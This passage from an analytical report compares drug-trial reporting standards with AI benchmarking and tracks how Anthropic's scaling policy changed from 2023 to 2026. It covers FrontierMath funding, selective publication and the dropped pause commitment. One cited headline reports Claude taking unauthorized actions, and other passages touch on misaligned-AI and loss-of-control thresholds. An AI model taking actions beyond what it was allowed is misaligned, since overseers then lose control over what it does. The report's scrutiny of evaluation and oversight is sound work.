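Reporting rules increasingly help readers check a trial for themselves. CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reporting randomised trials, asks authors where and when they registered the trial, where readers can find the protocol, analysis plan and data, and what role the funder played. Its accompanying guidance, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, says that a conflict of interest is a risk of influence and does not indicate wrongdoing. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance for trial protocols, counts ties to political, religious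 and advocacy groups as conflicts, as well as ties to companies.

### What carries over to AI testing

Most of the routes on the list have a counterpart in AI. A developer can choose which danger to test for, which rival models to include, which score to put first and whether to publish at all. The closest equivalent to dose is the computing time and number of attempts each model gets. If a developer allowed its own model ten attempts at each problem and a rival's model one, the comparison could be misleading even if every answer were marked correctly. Blinding is also possible, since the people grading answers don't need to know which model wrote them.

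The figure of 1.27 does not apply to AI because it reflects how much freedom drug and device companies had under medicine's rules, and AI developers work under different rules. To calculate a comparable figure for AI, researchers would need to compare developers' own tests with many independent tests of the same kinds of models.

Trial registration would be hard to copy in AI. In September 2004, several leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered at the start. The journals could insist on this because companies wanted to publish in them. An AI developer can announce a score on its own website without an editor's approval.

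Registration would also prove less for AI tests than for drug trials. A drug trial needs patients, hospitals and often years of work, so a company cannot easily run one in secret first to see whether it will succeed. A developer can run many AI tests privately in an afternoon and then register the one it expects to pass. An AI registry would therefore need a record of every run, including those before registration.

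Researchers can release anonymised patient data without spoiling the trial that produced it, but publishing a benchmark's questions and answers can spoil the benchmark, because developers can train later models on them.

One large advantage of AI testing over drug trials is that outsiders can often repeat a test in days, provided the developer gives them access to the same version of the model. Repeating a drug trial means recruiting new patients and waiting for their results.

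## Benchmarks paid for or run by AI developers

Outsiders need both the model and the questions to repeat an AI test, and sometimes the model's developer owns the questions. The best-documented example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI also had most of the answers when it announced a record score.

A developer that pays for or runs a benchmark could shape the questions to suit its models, exploit its access to the answers, or publish only the scores it likes. There is much more evidence of selective publication than of slanted questions or leaked answers.

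### OpenAI's agreement with Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. The problems were unpublished, and most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch would use them, according to a LessWrong post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

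OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI owns the problems and has the solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

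Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the announcement of o3, a new OpenAI model. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems. Epoch added a footnote to its paper that day thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not yet say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

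That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians had not been told. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told some of them, but not systematically. OpenAI was therefore responsible for the delay in naming it publicly, and Epoch was responsible for leaving many contributors uninformed.

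Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), a critique of how benchmarks concentrate power in AI research, says behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

The secrecy wronged the mathematicians, who could not decide for themselves whether to work for OpenAI, but it does not show that the score was wrong. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Epoch was still developing that set, the main safeguard against leaked answers, so it was not ready when OpenAI announced its record.

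### Why o3 scored 25 per cent in December and 10 in April

Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, and the model scored only about 10 per cent. Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI had used a prerelease version of the model in December, and that Epoch had since enlarged the set of problems.

The two tests probably also differed in computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in the December livestream that o3 passed 25 per cent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing power while answering. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* concludes that the December figure was likely an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the public one.

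Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and use other tools. It also lists 180 problems in the earlier set and 290 in the later one.

The change in the problem set cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, and 10 per cent of 290 is 29. If the larger set includes all the earlier problems, o3 solved at least 16 problems in December that it failed in April. Differences in the model, the scaffold or the computing power, or luck, must explain those.

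None of these explanations requires cheating, but they do mean that OpenAI advertised a score its customers could not expect from the product they received. Chen's remark about computing power was an honest qualification, but easy to miss beside a chart in OpenAI's marketing showing o3 at 25.2 per cent and the previous best model at 2 per cent. If the older models had much less computing power, the comparison resembles a drug trial that tests the rival drug at too low a dose.

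### Whether seeing the answers helped

If OpenAI trained its models on the FrontierMath solutions, the models should score higher on those problems than on the ones Epoch held out. Epoch has reported this comparison for several later models.

The benchmark has four tiers of difficulty. When Epoch made the comparisons, Tiers 1–3 had 290 private problems. OpenAI had all the questions but only 237 of the solutions. Tier 4, which was added later and is the hardest, had 48 private problems. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of these and neither for the other 20.

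| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where Epoch held it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

The GPT-5 Pro percentages are calculated from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports that five of the eight problems the model solved were held out. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Leaked answers would have had the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", which means learning particular test problems so closely that the score overstates the model's general ability.

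The result for Tiers 1–3 is less reassuring, because GPT-5.4 Pro did ten percentage points better on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that neither of the model's differences is statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems in these tiers, Epoch could easily miss a real advantage. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 25 points better on the problems OpenAI had solutions for.

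The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. If the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 happen to be easier, they could hide a benefit from seeing the answers to the others. The best check would be to compare OpenAI's models with those of a company that had seen none of the problems. If a Google model solved 60 per cent of the held-out problems and 10 per cent of the rest, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro's 50 and 18 per cent would look suspicious, because it would be behind on the held-out problems but ahead on those OpenAI had seen. Epoch's posts on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do not include this comparison.

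These results are also weak evidence about o3's score in December 2024, since they come from later models. A developer can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing different versions of a model on the problems and keeping what works. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. If a company did choose versions this way, its model might improve on the held-out problems too, so the comparison would not reveal it. The company would have an unfair advantage over rivals who couldn't see the problems, but the model's improvement could still be real.

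### FrontierMath in late 2026

Although OpenAI owns the benchmark, a Google system took the Tier 4 record in May 2026 by solving 23 of the 48 problems, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and Google's developers did not see either. The system had no limit on how much text it could generate, so its score is not directly comparable with those of models that Epoch tested under a limit.

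FrontierMath also had a larger defect that was unrelated to its sponsor, and checking who paid for it would not have revealed the problem. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records. Such errors can make a model lose marks for correct answers. In January, for instance, Epoch found that GPT-5.2 Pro deserved credit for two Tier 4 answers that Epoch had originally marked wrong.

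Some questions were also easier than their authors intended. Epoch AI found, for example, that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently because it had come across a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the new model scored 98 per cent on the corrected Tier 4. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had now solved every problem in the tier at least once and that Epoch considered the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The solved problems include the ones Epoch held out, so leaked solutions can't explain how models solved those.

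Epoch has since built a test for which a sponsor can't give its model the answers, because nobody has them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none. People still influence the questions, since Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest.

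### When a developer writes the questions

Developers also build benchmarks themselves, and they could choose tasks that suit their own models. A developer's win on its own benchmark is weak evidence of bias unless its models do worse on similar tests built by others. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reported that GPT-5.2 came first on FrontierScience, OpenAI's test of scientific reasoning, but GPT-5.2 may have won because it was the best model at science.

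On three benchmarks that OpenAI published in 2025, the first place went to a model from its rival Anthropic:

- *SWE-Lancer* consists of freelance software jobs with real prices attached. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most.
- *PaperBench* asks models to reproduce the results of recent AI research papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the main comparison, although OpenAI's o1 overtook it with a scaffold that made models keep working for longer.
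- *GDPval* covers work tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals judge against the work of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 came first.

These results count in OpenAI's favour, because a company determined to look best could have changed the tasks or withheld the benchmarks. *PaperBench* is particularly good evidence, since OpenAI had a result in which its own model won but led with the one in which it lost.

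The three benchmarks do not show that OpenAI always behaves this way. Outsiders don't know how many benchmarks it built and never published. It can also decide whether to report a score for each new model. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it gave no result on GDPval, according to EconoTimes (2026). The model may have done badly, or OpenAI may have lost interest in the test.

A more direct way to look for slanted questions is to have several companies' models write them and see whether each model does best on the questions it wrote. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) did this for the narrow programming skill of deciding whether a version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement. In one system, for example, the requirement ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later, so version 1.0.5 fails. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 questions from the same instructions, and another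 60 came from official test suites. The researchers discarded the models' suggested answers and kept a question only if two independently written programs agreed on the answer.

| Model | Correct on own company's questions | Correct on the other two companies' questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
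| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

No model had a statistically significant advantage on its own company's questions. The only significant difference was Gemini's, and it went the other way.

Five of the six models did do better on their own company's questions, and with 60 questions each, the test could have missed a moderate advantage. For GPT-4.1, the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of 2 points to an advantage of 22. But Gemini may have written the hardest questions, which would explain the whole table without any such advantage. Gemini would then do worse on its own questions, while the Claude and GPT models would do worse on the other two companies' questions because those include Gemini's. Comparing all six models on each company's questions separately would show whether this is right.

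SemVerBench therefore eases the worry that a model does better on questions merely because a related model wrote them. It doesn't test what happens when a company with money at stake tries questions on its own model and discards the ones the model fails. Chen and Liu gave all three question-writing models the same instructions, and none of the companies chose which questions to keep.

### Choosing which score to publish

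The strongest evidence of developers' influence on benchmarks is that some have chosen which of their scores to publish. On the website LMArena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine a public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that LMArena had let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

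This is the problem of repeated attempts again, on a large scale. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, even if every voter were honest. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller company whose models compete with Meta's, so they also had an interest in the complaint. That is a reason to check the count of private versions, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

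Trying 27 versions is not necessarily misleading. If some are better than others, testing is a sensible way to find them, and new votes after the release will gradually correct a lucky score. But this works only if the company releases the version it tested. Meta promoted Llama 4 with a high LMArena ranking that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download.

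Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft, who quote the interview, treat this as an admission of manipulation. It is serious evidence from a former senior employee, but LeCun had left Meta by then and was not speaking for it. It is also unclear from the remark how much any particular score was affected.

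A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without changing the model. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search or sort it by meaning. These models often take a short instruction along with the text, and benchmarks usually test each model with only one instruction per task. The paper tested six models on 11 tasks, using about 40 reasonable instructions for each task.

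Most of the models' published scores were above the median for these instructions. If developers had picked instructions at random, about half would have been below it. When the researchers gave one model its best instructions and left the others unchanged, that model could rise in the ranking, and one went from fifth place to third. When they also gave the other models their worst instructions, any of the six could come first, including the one that was normally last.

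Some published scores were too low. The BGE family of models did unusually badly on several tasks with the instructions behind its official scores, which is hard to explain as deliberate inflation. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also point out that a developer may report the score from whichever instruction worked best during development without meaning to mislead anyone. If a developer tells its users which instruction to use, they should expect the score with that instruction. A published score above the median misleads only people who write their own instructions or use the score to compare models.

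Developers have the same latitude when an independent body runs the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI put the higher score in its announcement. Both scores are genuine, and the higher one may be the better guide for customers who will use a similar setup, but someone comparing companies needs the standard one. Readers could find both because the foundation published them.

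Selective publication also affects claims about AI solving open problems in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not". A computer-checked proof is correct however many attempts failed before it. But unless the failures are reported too, nobody can work out how often the model succeeds or what each success costs.

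### How often somebody else checks

Many model releases come with no outside test. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, drew a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Developers reran rival models under the same conditions as their own in eight reports, and copied at least some rival scores from other reports in 22. A copied score may come from a test with different settings, so the difference between two scores may reflect the settings as much as the models.

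Only four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run or gave any measure of how much results vary between runs, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards did. This omission makes small differences between models hard to interpret, but it is not a sign of dishonesty, because training a large model more than once is extremely expensive.

Türkoğlu also looked for reports that gave a known technique a new name and hid its origin, which would resemble the substitution in *Of Pandas and People*. None of the five candidates hid the technique's origin. The Falcon model's developers, for example, used the term "multigroup" for an existing technique but gave its usual name and credited its source in the same sentence. The search was small and did not cover model names, but it does not support the idea that AI developers routinely relabel old methods as new ones.

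No human has checked the classifications behind these counts. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classified the reports, and a third from xAI decided the cases where they differed. A program confirmed that the quotations they relied on were in the reports. Their classifications agreed well on whether a report included third-party tests, so that figure is probably close. The sample leaves out AI models without a linked research paper, which are the least documented, so the true share with outside testing may be lower.

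*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that makes it easier to see who produced a score. The tool gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and labels each result as first-party, third-party or a collaboration. It also flags missing test settings and cases where different organisations report different scores for the same model.

For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, and that party was usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for about 15 per cent of results on agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out multi-step tasks, and for less than 1 per cent on safety benchmarks. The safety figure may understate how often developers are the only source, because much of the data comes from public leaderboards, which are less likely to include tests that a company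 designs for its own safety decisions.

In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold. Reuel and colleagues do not report whether the developers' scores were usually higher, so this can't be compared with the sponsor effect in drug trials. Some of the differences probably come from chance or different settings, but the settings are often impossible to check. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the developers supplied none of the basic information needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders supplied only 17 per cent of it.

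The first-party and third-party labels are useful, but they describe who ran a test, not who paid for the questions or had the answers. OpenAI's own run in December 2024 was a first-party evaluation, and Epoch's run of o3 in April 2025 was a third-party evaluation on the same benchmark. OpenAI owned the benchmark and had most of the solutions both times.

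## Where AI companies' safety frameworks came from

The parents' lawyers in Dover needed a subpoena to see the drafts of *Of Pandas and People*, but anyone can download successive versions of Anthropic's safety framework for free. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists eight versions on its website, dated from September 2023 to May 2026, four with the changes marked. A ninth took effect in July 2026.

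Other companies and several governments have written similar documents. The six steps drawn from the work on *Pandas* work well for these documents, except that outsiders have only the published versions. Outsiders can compare those to see what changed and when, but they have to rely mostly on Anthropic for the reasons.

### Two documents from September 2023

A responsible scaling policy states how capable a model a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. "Scaling" means making models more capable. The idea comes from ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* lists five things a good policy should cover:

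- Limits: which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue.
- Protections: which safeguards the developer needs in order to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs.
- Response: whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot catch up.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word, and how it may change the policy.

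In one of ARC Evals' examples, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the biology needed to make a weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model. The developer should not deploy the model, even internally, if it couldn't prevent misuse, and should avoid building more models with such abilities until its security was good enough to prevent theft.

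Anthropic's first policy drew on ARC Evals' work, although it took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals posted this account. Anthropic (2023) wrote that its commitments followed "the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration".

Anthropic also said it had loosely modelled its "AI safety levels", or ASLs, on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and it mentioned policy proposals emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States. The policy therefore drew on several sources, as the Louisiana bill did in Matzke's family tree.

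### What the authors wanted, and the word "responsible"

METR now describes the policies as a first step that concerned laboratories could take themselves, and says "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". ARC Evals edited that paragraph on 26 October 2023, explaining in a footnote that some readers feared the group would seem to be offering the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate worldwide pause.

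Because the passage is a clarification made a month later, it is weaker evidence of the original purpose than an unedited sentence would be. But it fits the surrounding argument, in which ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and hoped that developers' experience with them would make later audits and laws work better. ARC Evals also marked the edit and linked to the original. It did have a stake, since policies built around tests for dangerous capabilities would increase demand for its kind of work.

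Critics also objected to the name "responsible scaling." It implies that companies can responsibly keep building more capable models, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. A name such as "conditional scaling policy" would have described the same rules without praising them.

The objection is fair, but it concerns the label, and readers can ignore the word "responsible" and assess the rest of the policy. Most later documents of this kind used "safety framework" or "frontier AI framework" instead.

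### The definitions side by side

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), which the UK and South Korean governments announced jointly. The commitments include all five of ARC Evals' components, though the main text does not credit ARC Evals. The companies promised to assess risks, set thresholds, explain their safeguards, decide in advance what to do if a model crossed a threshold, and account publicly for all this. They could define the thresholds by estimated risk or existing safeguards as well as by capability.

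The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a Code of Practice gives them a way to comply. Independent experts produced three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July 2025. From the first draft on, the experts asked each signatory to write a "Safety and Security Framework".

The Code's first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final version leaves it out of the four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This change brought the Code closer to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which had left bias to the company's other work.

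California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds, assessments and safeguards, and the state can fine them for failing to follow it. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

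| Document | What counts as too dangerous | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, September 2023 | Capabilities that its current protections cannot handle | Pause until the protections improve |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Capabilities that call for safeguards it doesn't yet have, to prevent thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Pause scaling or delay release |
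| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risks above a threshold the company considers intolerable | In the extreme, not develop or deploy the model |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Systemic risks that fail the company's own criteria | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| SB 53, September 2025 | A risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Publish a framework and follow it |
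| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |

Thresholds, evaluations and protections appear in all of these documents. A duty to stop remains in the EU Code but is missing from both state laws, although their forerunners included one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it, but later amendments removed the ban.

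The threshold for catastrophic harm also changed, from thousands of deaths in Anthropic's definition to 51 deaths or serious injuries in California's. Lawmakers who were simply copying Anthropic would be unlikely to lower it so far.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that the principles behind its policy and similar ones had "helped to inform" the two state laws and the EU Code. Anthropic benefits from that claim, but Williams and Freund make a stronger one in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. They call company frameworks a foundation for the laws and count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic.

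The definitions alone would not prove that the frameworks were based on an earlier one. Identifying a danger, setting a limit and applying controls is ordinary risk management, and biosafety officers were doing it long before AI companies. The more distinctive shared feature is that each company chooses and publishes its own thresholds. That supports Anthropic's claim, but it is much weaker evidence than the long matching passages that connected the drafts of *Pandas*.

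### How Anthropic's rules changed before 2026

Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024 and admitted that it had not fully followed the old one. It said it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy may have required it to. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to leave the required safety margin, which was meant to show that a model could grow sixfold before becoming dangerous.

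The new version extended the deadline to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic could easily have concealed the three-day delay if it had wanted to. But the changes also relaxed rules that the company had just failed to meet, so readers were right to check whether the next changes followed the same pattern.

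Anthropic loosened its safety framework twice shortly before it faced a demanding obligation. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before first training a model that needed the third. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective from 31 March, dropped that promise on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its third-level security had to stop. It activated the third-level safeguards for the first time that month.

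Anthropic said it made the May change because the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, rather than from an employee stealing the model. That makes sense for biological weapons. The timing still suggests that Anthropic was adjusting the standard to what it could achieve, although a company might also notice a standard's faults only when trying to apply it.

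In 2023, "ASL" could refer to a model or to a set of safeguards, but from October 2024 it referred only to safeguards.

### The end of the pause commitment

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divided the company's old commitments in two. Anthropic would carry out some measures, including its existing third-level protections, whatever its competitors did. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4, from July 2026, covers pausing in more detail but does not commit the company to it.

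The company's words about stopping can be followed through the versions, starting with the first policy and then Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024):

| Version | Anthropic's words | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling" or delay deployment | Whenever its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models | Unless its safeguards keep risk acceptable |
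| 2.1, March 2025 | The same | The same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Of its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing" | In cases its specific commitments do not cover |

The verb "pause" occurs only once in Version 3.0, in a warning about what might happen if one developer paused while others carried on. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether they apply.

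Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every developer. If one stopped while others continued with weak protections, the careless companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic added three practical difficulties:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
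- Governments had been slow to act.
- A single company might find the higher safety levels impossible to reach. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have solved this by defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but it said that would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

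Another reason, Williams and Freund report, was that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had made the risk of a misaligned model acceptable. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation.

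Version 3.0 removed the threshold for AI that could do all the work of one entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, Anthropic had redefined that as the ability either to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or to double the rate of progress.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, making it harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In February, a model met it if it could "significantly help" a team make something far worse than COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to replace scarce world-class experts, but the harm had only to match COVID-19. Anthropic says the new wording follows the real threat more closely, and comparing the two versions gives no reason to think the company was only making things easier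 for itself.

### Whether the commitment was ever firm

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. An executive defended the change, telling TIME magazine in remarks quoted by Semafor that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

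The old policy had always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version extended this to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The idea goes back to ARC Evals, which suggested in 2023 that a developer might continue scaling if competitors' scaling posed an unacceptable risk. But the developer would first have to exhaust other remedies, including intensive campaigning for regulation, and then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic therefore did not invent its argument about competitors as an excuse in 2026. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanks for help with the framing and language of its 2023 account,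 later led the work on Version 3.0.

Even so, Anthropic had encouraged people to think of the commitment as firm. Karnofsky called it "implied", according to Williams and Freund, but Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting". In Version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had previously promised acceptable risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That description leaves out the footnote and supports the critics' reading.

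Anthropic also wrote in its 2023 policy that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Under Version 3.0, it may now justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. It must then also describe the competition, state what it has done to press for regulation, and get approval from its board and a separate oversight trust.

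The rewrite is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. The signatories agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, whatever competitors did. Anthropic could reply that the commitments also let companies change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly, as Anthropic did.

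Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. But they warned that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

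The reports also offer less in exchange than they first appear to. Williams and Freund note that much of their content resembles what companies are already expected to report under SB 53 and the EU Code. Anthropic does publish its reports, with some redactions, while reports under those rules go mainly to officials. By this point, the company was drawing ideas from the laws as well as contributing ideas to them.

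### Pausing without a rule

Anthropic has slowed down since it dropped the commitment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

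These decisions weaken the claim that a company cannot slow down alone, but only as it applies to short delays. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 2023 commitment could have required a pause of any length.

The delays also differ from the old policy because outsiders can't predict them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Under the 2023 policy, an outsider who knew that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards could say that Anthropic was obliged to stop, but no outsider could have said in advance that a six-week delay was required.

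Axios describes "pacing" as the blander term that the leading companies have settled on. It could be a new label for pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down enough to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A six-week delay to improve safeguards is the kind of step that the 2023 policy called a pause. The main difference is that voluntary pacing by a company has no fixed trigger.

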